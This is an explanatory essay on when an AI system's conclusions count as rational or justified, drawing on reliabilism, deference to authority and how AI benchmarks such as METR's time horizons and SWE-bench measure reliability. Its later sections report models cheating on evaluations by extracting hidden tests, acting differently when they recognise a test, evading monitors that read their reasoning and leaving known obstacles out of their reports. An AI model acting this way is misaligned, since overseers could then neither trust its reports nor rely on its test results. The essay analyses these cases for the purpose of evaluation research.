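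A stricter standard is responsiveness to reasons, which requires beliefs to change when the evidence for them changes. Pollock gives an example in *Rational Cognition*. Jones, whom you trust, tells you that it is raining, so it is reasonable to believe him. Then Smith, whom you trust equally, tells you that it isn't. You should now suspend judgment, and it would be irrational to go on believing Jones even if he was right. Pollock says that the traditional idea of a justified belief concerns the procedures a person follows, and that someone can follow them faultlessly without gaining knowledge.

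Researchers can apply this standard to an AI system without knowing the right answer themselves. For example, they could tell it that half of the bee studies were fraudulent and see whether its confidence falls. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that language models were confident and accurate when given true evidence, but responded inconsistently when the evidence conflicted. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) used established rationality questionnaires and found a high overall level of rationality, especially in larger models. *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that a system can respond to reasons without always choosing the best action, and that current language models arguably do so to some degree. Doing well on all these measures does not guarantee that a model's conclusion about bees is correct.

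In 1983, Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer described an extreme case of good reasoning that leads to error. In one version, Anna has all your experiences and apparent memories and reasons exactly as you do. But a demon produces her experiences to deceive her, and the trees and tables she believes in don't exist. Many people judge that Anna's beliefs are just as justified as yours, although her methods are wholly unreliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* explains that this judgment implies a belief can be justified without coming from a reliable process, which contradicts Goldman's theory.

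Cohen argued that if Anna's beliefs fit her evidence, we can't hold her responsible for circumstances she has no way of knowing about. Few people would call her irrational for thinking she has hands, and anyone who did would have to say where her reasoning goes wrong.

In 1986, Goldman replied by proposing that reliability be measured in "normal worlds", worlds that match our general beliefs about the actual one. Perception is reliable in such worlds, so Anna's beliefs count as justified. But clairvoyance isn't, so this version implies that clairvoyance could never justify a belief, even in a world where it always worked. In 1988, he gave another reply, calling Anna's beliefs "weakly" justified because she is blameless and reserving "strong" justification for beliefs that come from reliable processes. BonJour objected that Anna seems at least as justified as we are. A brainwashed person may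 also be blameless, and Anna's beliefs are surely better justified than his.

Ernest Sosa and Juan Comesaña relied on the fact that Anna's methods, though unreliable in her world, would be reliable in a world without the demon. *Epistemic justification in (Hu)man and Machine*, an essay that applies the problem to language models, similarly compares her to a machine learning model that encounters data unlike its training data. Baysan (2017), in *A New Response to the New Evil Demon Problem*, argues that reliabilists can accept that Anna's beliefs are justified without changing their theory. If reliability is a disposition, Anna's eyesight may have it even though it never manifests in her world, much as a glass wrapped in foam is still fragile.

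Jonathan Sutton denies that Anna's beliefs are justified, but he needn't call her irrational, because he doesn't think "rational" and "justified" mean the same thing. Under Goldman's theory, too, a person can hold unjustified beliefs without being irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman set out to define justified belief without using the notion of rationality.

The critic's first premise is therefore false if "rational" means "well reasoned". Someone who knew about the demon could call Anna rational and still refuse to believe anything she said about trees. But the company probably means more, since it is inviting people to believe that bees feel pain. If its spokesman added that he had no idea whether this kind of reasoning usually leads to correct answers on such questions, most listeners would think he had taken back the announcement.

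Pollock's account also suggests a connection between the two meanings. He treats rational thought as the solution to the problem of designing a thinker that achieves certain objectives. A designer who wants the thinker to have true beliefs will choose procedures that can be expected to produce them. It would be odd for the designer to praise a procedure with no view on whether it works.

### Reliable but untested

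Externalists object to the demand for evidence. They hold that facts a person is unaware of can help to justify their beliefs, and Goldman's theory is one version of this view. *Epistemic justification in (Hu)man and Machine* compares a chatbot with Alice, whose uncle has told her that he is moving to the capital of Italy. When he writes to her from Rome, she infers that Rome is the capital. The chatbot gives the same answer when asked. Goldman's theory can count both answers as justified, whether or not anyone has tested the methods that produced them. By the same standard, the conclusion about bees is justified if the system's way of weighing the evidence is in fact reliable.

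But this doesn't justify the company in saying so. An externalist also has to ask how the company came to believe that its system was reliable. Suppose ten companies have untested systems that write equally convincing reports, but only three of the systems are reliable on questions about animal minds. If every company vouches for its system because the reports are convincing, seven of the ten assertions will be false. Reliabilism would count even the three true assertions as unjustified, because the process behind them usually leads to error. A company that hadn't tested its system could avoid this criticism only if it had some other reliable way to tell good systems from bad ones.

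*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* supports the critic more directly. It argues that when people can't see for themselves why a claim is true, rationality requires them to evaluate the reliability of its source. It also argues that language models pass on information reliably but without reflective justification for it, which leaves the evaluation to their users.

Yet we rarely evaluate people before we believe them. A tourist who asks a stranger the way to the station doesn't first test how well the stranger knows the city. Many philosophers think we are entitled to trust what other people tell us unless we have a reason not to. If this entitlement covers AI systems too, the company may not need any evidence of reliability.

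Whether the entitlement to trust what we are told covers AI systems depends on where it comes from. It may rest on speakers intending to inform us and taking responsibility for what they say. The philosopher Mark Ryan has argued that nobody can hold an AI system responsible for its outputs, and if he is right, this kind of entitlement doesn't cover AI systems. Wright suggests another possible basis, that people may trust the sources without which they couldn't inquire into anything. This may cover perception, but people inquired without AI systems until recently. If the entitlement instead comes from long experience of strangers giving correct directions, it depends on evidence after all, and that evidence doesn't concern claims about the minds of bees.

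People's trust in AI systems is also poor evidence that the systems deserve it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that the mere appearance of an explanation can make people trust an AI's output, even if the explanation is random and unrelated to the output.

### Instruments, experts and neural networks

Scientists trust instruments and colleagues without checking every result. Deep learning models, which are large neural networks that learn from data, resemble both. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, concludes that scientists' reasons for trusting instruments and colleagues don't justify trusting these models.

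Duede first considers the models' track records. A model's high score on data it didn't see during training is a reason to expect good results on similar data. However, training often produces many models with equally high scores that behave very differently in practice. In some fields, unusual cases are also too common and varied for any test to include them all. Scientists can't inspect the rules a model has learned, so they often can't tell where it will fail. Duede concludes that a track record alone doesn't justify believing that a model is reliable.

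Scientists have more than a track record to justify relying on instruments. In a Geiger counter, radiation passing through a gas in an electric field frees an electron, which frees others and produces a charge the device can detect. Under the right conditions, this is physically necessary. Scientists don't even have to understand the process. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody at the time could adequately explain how lenses bend light.

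Other instruments depend on theory. A computer simulation of a double pendulum, for example, uses mathematical methods that scientists understand to solve equations they can justify. In principle, they could do the same calculations by hand. Scientists can also see every calculation in a neural network, but they don't know what general principles the calculations embody or when those principles apply. The network's output also has no direct physical connection to the world, unlike a thermometer's reading, which rises because heat expands the mercury.

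Training connects a network that diagnoses skin cancer to real moles, but only to those in its training photographs. This doesn't guarantee that the network will respond correctly to an unfamiliar kind of mole, whereas the mercury in a thermometer expands in the same way in every room.

Trust in experts depends on reasons. Duede imagines a physicist who believes a theorem because a mathematician has told her it is true. She can't follow the proof, but she knows that the mathematician is well regarded and that other mathematicians have reviewed the proof, so she has good grounds to think that somebody has good reasons for the theorem. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. With a neural network, the chain may have no such end. Even if the network has reasons for its outputs, people can't examine them. Researchers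 can estimate how an output would change if the input changed, but they then have to infer what the network was responding to.

Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning. He expects the justification to come from new methods for studying networks experimentally, as scientists study the rest of nature. He based his criticisms on the methods available in 2022 and was mainly discussing models that classify and predict.

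A system that writes a report about bees also gives reasons in plain English. Competent readers can check a mathematical proof without considering where it came from. But the conclusion about bees depends on how much weight each of thousands of studies deserves, and on why certain behaviour should be a sign of pain at all, and readers can assess only part of this. The report may also leave out what led the system to its conclusion. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a language model asked to explain an answer produces reasons that would make sense of it, not a record of its internal computations.

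Duede's criticism of track records supports the critic, because a system that succeeds on questions with known answers may not succeed on questions about animal minds. But it doesn't show that evidence of reliability is impossible to get. If the system correctly predicted the results of unpublished experiments on bees, that would be some evidence that it weighs the research well. The critic would do better to claim only that the available evidence is too weak, for some questions, to support the company's announcement.

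### Do people pass the same test?

Alston argued that nobody can test perception or memory without relying on them. If we can't call a conclusion rational until someone has independently tested the method behind it, human conclusions don't seem to qualify either. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* makes a similar comparison about explanations, arguing that people who explain their answers have no more access to the workings of their brains than a language model has to its own computations.

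The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that nobody can take appropriate responsibility for the workings of an opaque AI system. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters replies that Koskinen overlooks similarities between human and AI opacity, and that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable even when humans do all the research.

The critic can reply that an AI system isn't a basic source in Alston's sense. We have to use perception to test anything, but we can test an AI system on many questions with our own eyes, memories and reasoning. It might fail those tests, so it is reasonable to ask for them.

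We also know a good deal about how people make mistakes, but may know less about how AI systems do. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites evidence that language models make systematically different errors from people when writing computer code. A clear explanation is usually a sign that a person understands a subject, but it may be a weaker sign in a system that fails in different ways. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adds that AI systems don't hesitate, show self-doubt, or reason in a way that others can follow. That is too strong for current chatbots, which often express doubt and write out reasoning, but these signs may not mean the same thing in a chatbot as in a person.

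Another difference is that people have similar senses and brains, and their parents and teachers have corrected them since childhood. Lange notes that experts share a framework of reasons with other people, who can partly reconstruct how an expert reached a judgment even when the expert doesn't explain it.

These are good reasons to trust people more readily than AI systems on everyday questions, but they are much weaker when the question is whether bees feel pain. People's faculties developed by dealing with food, predators and one another, and teachers can correct only the mistakes they recognise. None of this shows that a biologist who has read the same 5,000 studies can judge the question well. Our shared history helps us follow her argument and notice carelessness, but if people in general are mistaken about which animals can suffer, she probably is too.

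A consistent critic should therefore treat the biologist the same way. We may call her conclusion well reasoned, but without evidence we can't claim that her method is a good guide. Comparing AI systems with people removes a double standard, but it doesn't give the company any evidence for its announcement.

### When to defer

An epistemic authority is a source that knows much more than you do about a subject and can help you learn it. Patients treat doctors as authorities. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, people don't usually treat clocks or calculators that way, since these have no expertise, judgment or responsibility.

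Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can be authorities. Lange thinks some might be, because he regards superior reliability as more important than having beliefs or intending to communicate. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), deny that an AI system can have genuine expertise, however accurate it is. They argue that a person who uses an AI system successfully can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority.

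In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) answer Boisseau's recent criticism of the comparison between AI systems and experts. They say the comparison is meant to show that an AI system can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also suggest that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. If so, our reasons for trusting AI systems might combine some of our reasons for trusting instruments with some of our reasons for trusting people, even though Duede is right that neither set is enough alone.

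Lange discusses a view he calls AI preemptionism, which holds that an authority's output should replace the user's own reasons. The argument for it appeals to track records. Suppose an AI system judges correctly whether a mole is cancerous for 95 of 100 patients, and a doctor for 80. If their errors are independent, both should be right for 76 patients, only the system for 19, only the doctor for 4, and neither for the remaining patient. A doctor who always follows the system will be right for 95 patients. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she will be right for 87 or 88 on average.

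Lange objects that an authority may have missed something the user knows. If the doctor knows something about two patients that the system didn't consider, and correctly overrides it only for them, she will be right about 97 patients. But if she overrides it for ten patients and is right about only four of them, she will be right about 93 overall. Considering her own reasons therefore helps only if she can tell when they are better than the system's.

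Lange's own view is that an AI's output should count as a strong reason alongside the user's other reasons. Users should normally defer to a recognised authority, but they should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question is outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
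- The user has reasons that the system probably didn't consider.

He thinks that few current AI systems will easily qualify as authorities, although some rigorously tested systems for medical imaging come close.

Nobody has validated the company's system on questions about animal minds, so by Lange's rule nobody should defer to it about bees. The rule may be slightly too strict, because success on closely related questions should count for something. But that success would count because it was evidence of the system's reliability.

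People can defer to a source that isn't rational. *Of Opaque Oracles* uses AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to argue that scientists can rely on an opaque system without the kind of trust they place in one another. Biologists can compare AlphaFold2's predictions with shapes they have measured in a laboratory, so they don't need to decide whether its reasoning is rational.

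### Three verdicts on the bees

The company's announcement combines three claims: that the conclusion is rational, that the company is justified in saying so, and that the public should defer to it. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as in the following cases.

| Case | Is it rational? | Are we justified in saying so? | Should we defer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's belief in a tree, if we know about the demon | Yes, it is well reasoned | Yes | No |
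| A diagnosis from an opaque system that has passed extensive tests | Its method is a good guide, but its reasoning may be poor | Yes, if we mean only that the method is a good guide | Yes, on similar cases |
| The AI's conclusion about bees | Possibly, in either sense | Only if we mean "well reasoned" and have examined the reasoning | No |

The system's conclusion can be rational even if we can't test the system on questions about bees. It may have weighed the studies well, and its method may even be reliable. We can still judge its reasoning, as far as we can follow the report and see how the system responds to new evidence. But without testing the system, we can't claim that its method is a good guide, which is what most people would take the company to mean, and we shouldn't defer to it.

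People who don't defer to the system can still learn from its report. A regulator deciding whether to ban a pesticide this year might read it, find one of its arguments convincing and act on it. Her judgment about bees may be no better tested than the system's, but she can explain the argument to beekeepers and farmers, who can then look for mistakes in it. They would have no argument to check if her only reason for the ban were an AI system's conclusion that bees can feel pain.

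## What do tests of AI systems show about their claims?

The company with the report on bees might defend its system by citing the system's scores on checkable questions, which are questions whose answers someone can establish without relying on the method being tested. For example, someone can run a program to see whether it crashes, or compare Friday's forecast with Saturday's weather. Scores on such questions are the most direct evidence of how reliable an AI system is, but they are easy to misread. A score of 90% describes only how a particular system, using particular tools, did on a particular set of questions under particular marking rules.

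### Which cases should count?

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, imagines a user who can't see a photograph and believes it shows a dog because an image-recognition system labels it that way. In testing, the system correctly labelled more than 90% of the images its developers had kept out of its training. On Goldman's theory, her belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable. Philosophers have usually assumed that every case of the process in the actual world counts towards its reliability.

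Buijsman argues that almost no machine learning system is reliable by that measure. Many possible images are meaningless static, and few systems can answer "nonsense". Small changes to a picture of a yellow bus can make a system classify it as an ostrich. Systems also misclassify realistic pictures. In 2019, Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested a system that recognised vehicles perfectly in ordinary positions. When they rotated the vehicles, it labelled a scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute and an overturned fire truck as a bobsled. It misclassified 97% of the possible poses.

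Newer systems may do better, but the example shows how much a system's accuracy depends on the range of cases it is given. Suppose a system is right about 99% of upright vehicles and 3% of the rest. If it is used on a traffic camera, where one vehicle in a thousand is overturned, it will get 98.9% of its answers right. If it is used on a drone that photographs crash sites, where half the vehicles are on their sides, it will get 51% right.

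Since people can evidently learn things from such systems, Buijsman concludes that the relevant range must be smaller than all possible inputs. One could instead keep the full range and define the user's process more narrowly, as "believing this system about upright vehicles". Every case of that process could then count. This is the generality problem again, and Buijsman replies that most proposed solutions to it don't permit such narrow processes. Lyons, for example, sorts processes by the steps the mind goes through. A user who believes whatever appears on the screen goes through the same steps whether the bus is upright or overturned.

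James Beebe's solution permits narrow processes because it divides a process by every factor that affects how often it is right, but it is hard to know when to stop dividing. Suppose a child multiplies positive whole numbers by adding them, which gives the right answer only for 2 × 2. For numbers up to ten, the child's method is right for one pair in a hundred. If we keep narrowing the process, we end up with one that covers only 2 × 2 and is always right. If we narrowed every method this far, each would count as perfectly reliable in the cases it gets right and completely unreliable in the rest.

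Buijsman also considers Peter Graham's proposal to judge a process by how it performs in normal circumstances. But a system can fail in normal circumstances too. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that programs for telling men's faces from women's were right about 99% of the time for white men but, in the worst case, only 65.3% of the time for another group. If 800 of 1,000 test faces belonged to the first group and 200 to the second, the overall score would be 92%, which is not the accuracy for either group.

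Buijsman proposes two restrictions on the range of cases to count. The first concerns the content of the belief. If the system says "hammer", we should count only the cases in which it says "hammer" and those in which there is a hammer but it says something else. Image-recognition systems have been good at recognising teapots and hammers but bad at recognising screens and printers, so an average over all objects would be misleading.

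The second restriction is to inputs similar to the actual one. One measure of similarity takes the difference between two inputs on each feature, divides it by how much that feature typically varies, and adds up the results. Suppose two loan applicants differ by 5 years in age and $4,000 in income, and that age typically varies by 10 years and income by $8,000. The distance between them is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Buijsman adds that the range of inputs must be reasonably large, and that the system's success over that range must not be due to luck.

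Similarity is easier to measure for loan applicants than for photographs. Shifting a detailed photograph slightly to one side changes most of its pixels, but it still looks much the same to a person. Yet changing a single well-chosen pixel can make the system give an absurd answer. Buijsman counts only plausible changes, so someone has to judge which changes are plausible. A user who can't see the photograph also can't tell which range her case belongs to.

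Whether we restrict the range or narrow the process matters little to someone testing a system, because "the system is right about 99% of upright vehicles" and "classifying upright vehicles is a process that succeeds 99% of the time" are based on the same count. Either way, the tester should publish separate results for different kinds of cases.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates for coding agents that help the company's own researchers. OpenAI estimates that agents working alone succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A researcher who relied on the 46% figure would greatly overestimate how often the agents succeed at writing that code.

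Sometimes the test differs from real use in a way nobody has noticed. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* describes a model that learned to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The positive and negative X-rays came from different collections, and the model had partly learned to tell the collections apart, for example by the amount of space above a patient's shoulders. It did very well on test images because they came from the same two collections. Hospitals position their patients differently, so a good score on those images is very little evidence that the model will work at a new hospital.

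The paper also argues that we shouldn't trust such a model even if it is usually right. It compares the model's user to someone who reads the correct time off a stopped clock. On this view, a person knows something only if they couldn't easily have been wrong about it. A reliabilist can answer that relying on irrelevant features matters only if it leads to errors. But someone who knows what the model relies on has good reason to expect errors wherever patients stand differently, and should test it there before using it.

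### How should a tester count cheating?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do, a method it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do most of its software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives an AI agent the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to how long each task takes a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can work, since agents usually finish much faster than people.

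In June, METR (2026) reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

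| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

All three estimates come from the same attempts but treat cheating differently. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed without cheating, 40 succeed by cheating and 20 fail. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the cheating attempts are discarded and 80% if cheating counts as success. For Sol, discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

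METR's usual rule makes sense for someone who wants to hand over programming work. Ordinary work has no hidden answer for the model to find, so success from finding one wouldn't carry over. Pan and colleagues' rule would also count such a success as a failure, because it rejects right answers reached by invalid reasoning. But a security team that wants to know whether Sol could break into its systems might treat the same exploit as evidence of skill.

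The usual rule can also underestimate a model's ability. A model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly if cheating had been impossible, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. So 11.3 hours is a reasonable estimate of how Sol performs under those instructions, but it may underestimate what Sol could do if it kept to the rules.

### Fifty per cent or eighty?

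METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which it expects an agent to succeed four times in five. This has typically been about five times shorter than the 50% horizon. The two figures come from the same curve, which has the form

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* log₂(*h*/*t*).

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* measures how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 0.8, the left-hand side is ln 4, or about 1.39. If *b* is 0.6, then log₂(*h*/*t*) is about 2.3, so *h* is about five times *t*. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about two hours.

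The 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. In a January post, one of the measure's main authors at METR (2026) points out that getting better at very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Suppose a new version of the agent solves more of the longest tasks and does no worse on the others. The curve might flatten, with *b* falling to 0.4 and the 50% horizon rising to 16 hours. The 80% horizon would then fall from two hours to about an hour and a half.

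The 50% success rate used to define a model's horizon is an average across tasks, so the model's chance of success on a particular task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A programmer with a two-hour task would do better to find out which of these groups the task resembles than to rely on the average.

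*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's curve wrongly treats tasks of the same length as equally hard. It allows their difficulty to vary and concludes that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten. GPT-5's results support the assumption that difficulty varies, but the size of the correction depends on the model of difficulty, and the critique acknowledges that its model could be wrong.

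Many people need far more than 80% reliability. A company might trust a system with its payroll only if it was right at least 98% of the time. With *b* at 0.6, the ten-hour agent's 99% horizon on the curve is about three minutes, but that figure is unreliable. The January post estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If mistakes in the test made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

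The human times are also uncertain. When METR expanded its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others (METR, 2026). In March, METR (2026) discussed a correction to its statistical method that had reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. These problems matter a great deal to someone choosing between two models whose horizons are 20% apart, but they matter less for the overall trend because the horizons of successive models differ by so much.

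METR updated its measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. In the full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can do doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

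### One model, two scores

A language model can't open files or press buttons by itself. Engineers connect it to a harness, the software that gives it tools, passes on its actions and manages its memory. The method under test is therefore the model and its harness together.

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles on the harness that the testers use for every company's models. It solves 95% of them on a harness that its developer designed to manage the model's context, which is the information available to it while it works.

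The 60% is the better figure for comparing the model with its rivals. The comparison is fair in that every model uses the same harness, although that harness may suit some models better than others. The 95% is more useful to someone who wants to know what the model can do with its developer's own software. A difference between that 95% and another model's score on the standard harness can't be attributed to the models alone, because the software also differs.

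### Faults in the answer key

Comparing a system's answers with an answer key is useful only if the key is right. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from software projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and automatic tests check it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models had often failed to solve. At least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

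These faults push scores in opposite directions. The faulty tests affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved every problem correctly might score only 84%. A model that had memorised the official solutions would pass even the faulty tests. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore result from memorised solutions rather than better programming.

Auditors who examine only the problems that models fail will also miss tests that are too easy. These tests accept wrong solutions, which are then counted as successes. Finding such tests requires checking a random sample of the successes too.

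Companies can also train models on tasks like those in a benchmark. According to the January METR post, they can do this by trial and error if a computer can mark the tasks automatically. The benchmark is then likely to overestimate how well models do on real work, unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones used in training. The models' skills can still be real, but a high score may reflect their skill at tasks that are easy to mark more than their skill at real work.

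Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes a widely used index of AI capabilities. None of the models, including the two at the top of that index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Similarly, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of the research tasks AI systems can do at those companies. Real work includes unclear instructions and other people, which most benchmarks leave out, so neither comparison shows that the benchmark results were miscounted.

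### When a model recognises a test

If an AI system behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, its test results can be a poor guide to how it usually behaves. Police officers in a marked car would have the same problem estimating how fast people usually drive, because drivers tend to keep to the speed limit when they see a police car. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness.

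METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation it was undergoing. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. According to the same report, the new model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. So even if a monitor finds no mention of a test in that reasoning, the model may still have recognised one.

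A model can't solve a hard mathematical problem just by recognising that it is being tested, so solving one shows that it has the ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might deliberately do badly. Evaluation awareness causes the most trouble when testers want to know how a model usually behaves, such as whether it cheats or reports its own mistakes.

When an AI agent says "all the tests pass", its claim can be checked, but people who have delegated a job often don't check. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing what they had done. If a model leaves out less when it detects that it is being tested, its users may encounter more omissions than the testers did.

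Tests are weaker evidence of an agent's honesty if the agent can tell when it is being tested. If testers check 1,000 of an agent's reports and find no false ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of its reports in ordinary use are false, provided that it behaves the same way there. Now suppose the agent recognised 900 of the tests and is always honest when it recognises one. Only the other 100 reports are evidence about ordinary use, and they support a limit of about 3 in 100. If the agent recognised every test, the testers would have learned nothing about how honest it is at other times.

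Recent results on cheating are therefore encouraging but hard to interpret. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes tests by Gray Swan, a company that assesses AI risks. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the marking 0.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On this evidence, a successful result from Astra is much less likely to come from cheating than one from the other two models. But Astra also shows unusually strong signs of evaluation awareness, so some of the improvement may be limited to tests.

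METR took some comfort from Sol's obvious misbehaviour, reasoning that if OpenAI was catching and reporting bad conduct, it would probably also notice something worse. METR worried more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, since it might have learned to avoid detection. Good results aren't necessarily a bad sign, but testers need another way to tell honesty from concealment, such as checking work the model did for real users. METR says it would need deep access to a company's internal systems to settle the question, which a normal pre-release test doesn't provide.

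### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can avoid many of these problems by checking an answer without relying on whoever produced it. In a formal proof, the author writes every step in a programming language such as Lean, and a computer program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. If the program accepts the proof, nobody needs the author's track record to know that it is valid, whether it came from a famous mathematician, a language model or a random-number generator.

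Suppose a laboratory releases 700 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, and only some come with Lean proofs. A reader who wants to rely on a manuscript without a Lean proof must either follow its argument or have some evidence of how often the model's unchecked arguments are right.

The formal proofs may not provide that evidence, because the formalised manuscripts may not be comparable to the unformalised ones. Suppose 630 of the 700 manuscripts are correct, and the laboratory tries to formalise 400 chosen at random. It succeeds with the 360 correct ones and fails with the other 40, which have errors. The unformalised group then consists of those 40 and the 300 that nobody tried, 270 of which are correct. So only 79% of the unformalised manuscripts (270 of 340) are correct, compared with 90% of all 700. The proportion could be higher if the laboratory had left some manuscripts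 unformalised only because Lean lacked the necessary definitions. To estimate it, readers would need to know which proofs the laboratory had tried and failed to formalise.

A formal proof doesn't remove every doubt. The checker verifies the statement written in Lean, and somebody has to confirm that it means the same as the English claim. Suppose a manuscript states a theorem about prime numbers, but its formal version covers only even primes greater than two. There are no such numbers, so the checker will accept any conclusion about them. Readers also have to trust the checker and the assumptions it allows, although these are the same for thousands of proofs and many people have examined them.

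In November, thezvi wrote in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. He had earlier called it a "claimed" proof. The length makes little difference to Lean's checker. No person could have read 17.4 million lines, but mathematicians don't have to read even the shorter version to confirm the result. They need to examine the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, and run the checker themselves.

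### Forecasts and judgments

Forecasts can also be checked, but only after the event and only in large numbers. If a bill becomes law after an AI system gave it a 30% chance, the forecast wasn't necessarily bad. Unlike a proof, which can establish its conclusion whatever its author's record, a single forecast is worth little without a record or some other reason to trust the forecaster.

A useful record requires many forecasts. Suppose two systems' average Brier scores differ by 0.02, and the difference on a single question typically varies by about 0.2. The systems would need to answer about 400 independent questions for the gap to be twice its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance could shift it. Fifty questions about the same election would provide much less evidence than fifty unrelated ones, since one surprise could decide most of them.

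A system that forecasts an event before it happens can't have memorised the outcome or found it in an answer key, as it could with most benchmarks. Testing systems on past events is quicker, but their training data may describe those events. The most convincing record is therefore a system's record on questions that were still open when it answered. Even that record covers only the kinds of question people asked, so a system that forecasts next month's inflation well may still make useless forecasts about the next century.

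Other tasks have no answer key except people's opinions. METR's November update included some of these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are a reason not to assume that a system which does well at programming and proofs will judge an argument about the minds of bees equally well. They don't show that the models were wrong about the philosophical arguments, because people's scores are only a substitute for the right answer.

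## What can support an AI's conclusion when nobody can check it?

Nobody can yet check answers that depend on the future, such as a forecast for the year 2100. Nobody can be certain that a new AI system is safe until after its release, when a mistake may be impossible to undo. Other answers may never be checkable. For example, no later event will settle whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments.

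In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, sorts research by how people judge it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a benchmark. In what he calls normal science, researchers ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was worth doing, but they can run more experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate, people can do little except think about the arguments, and he considers humanity's record of agreement and progress much weaker in this kind of research.

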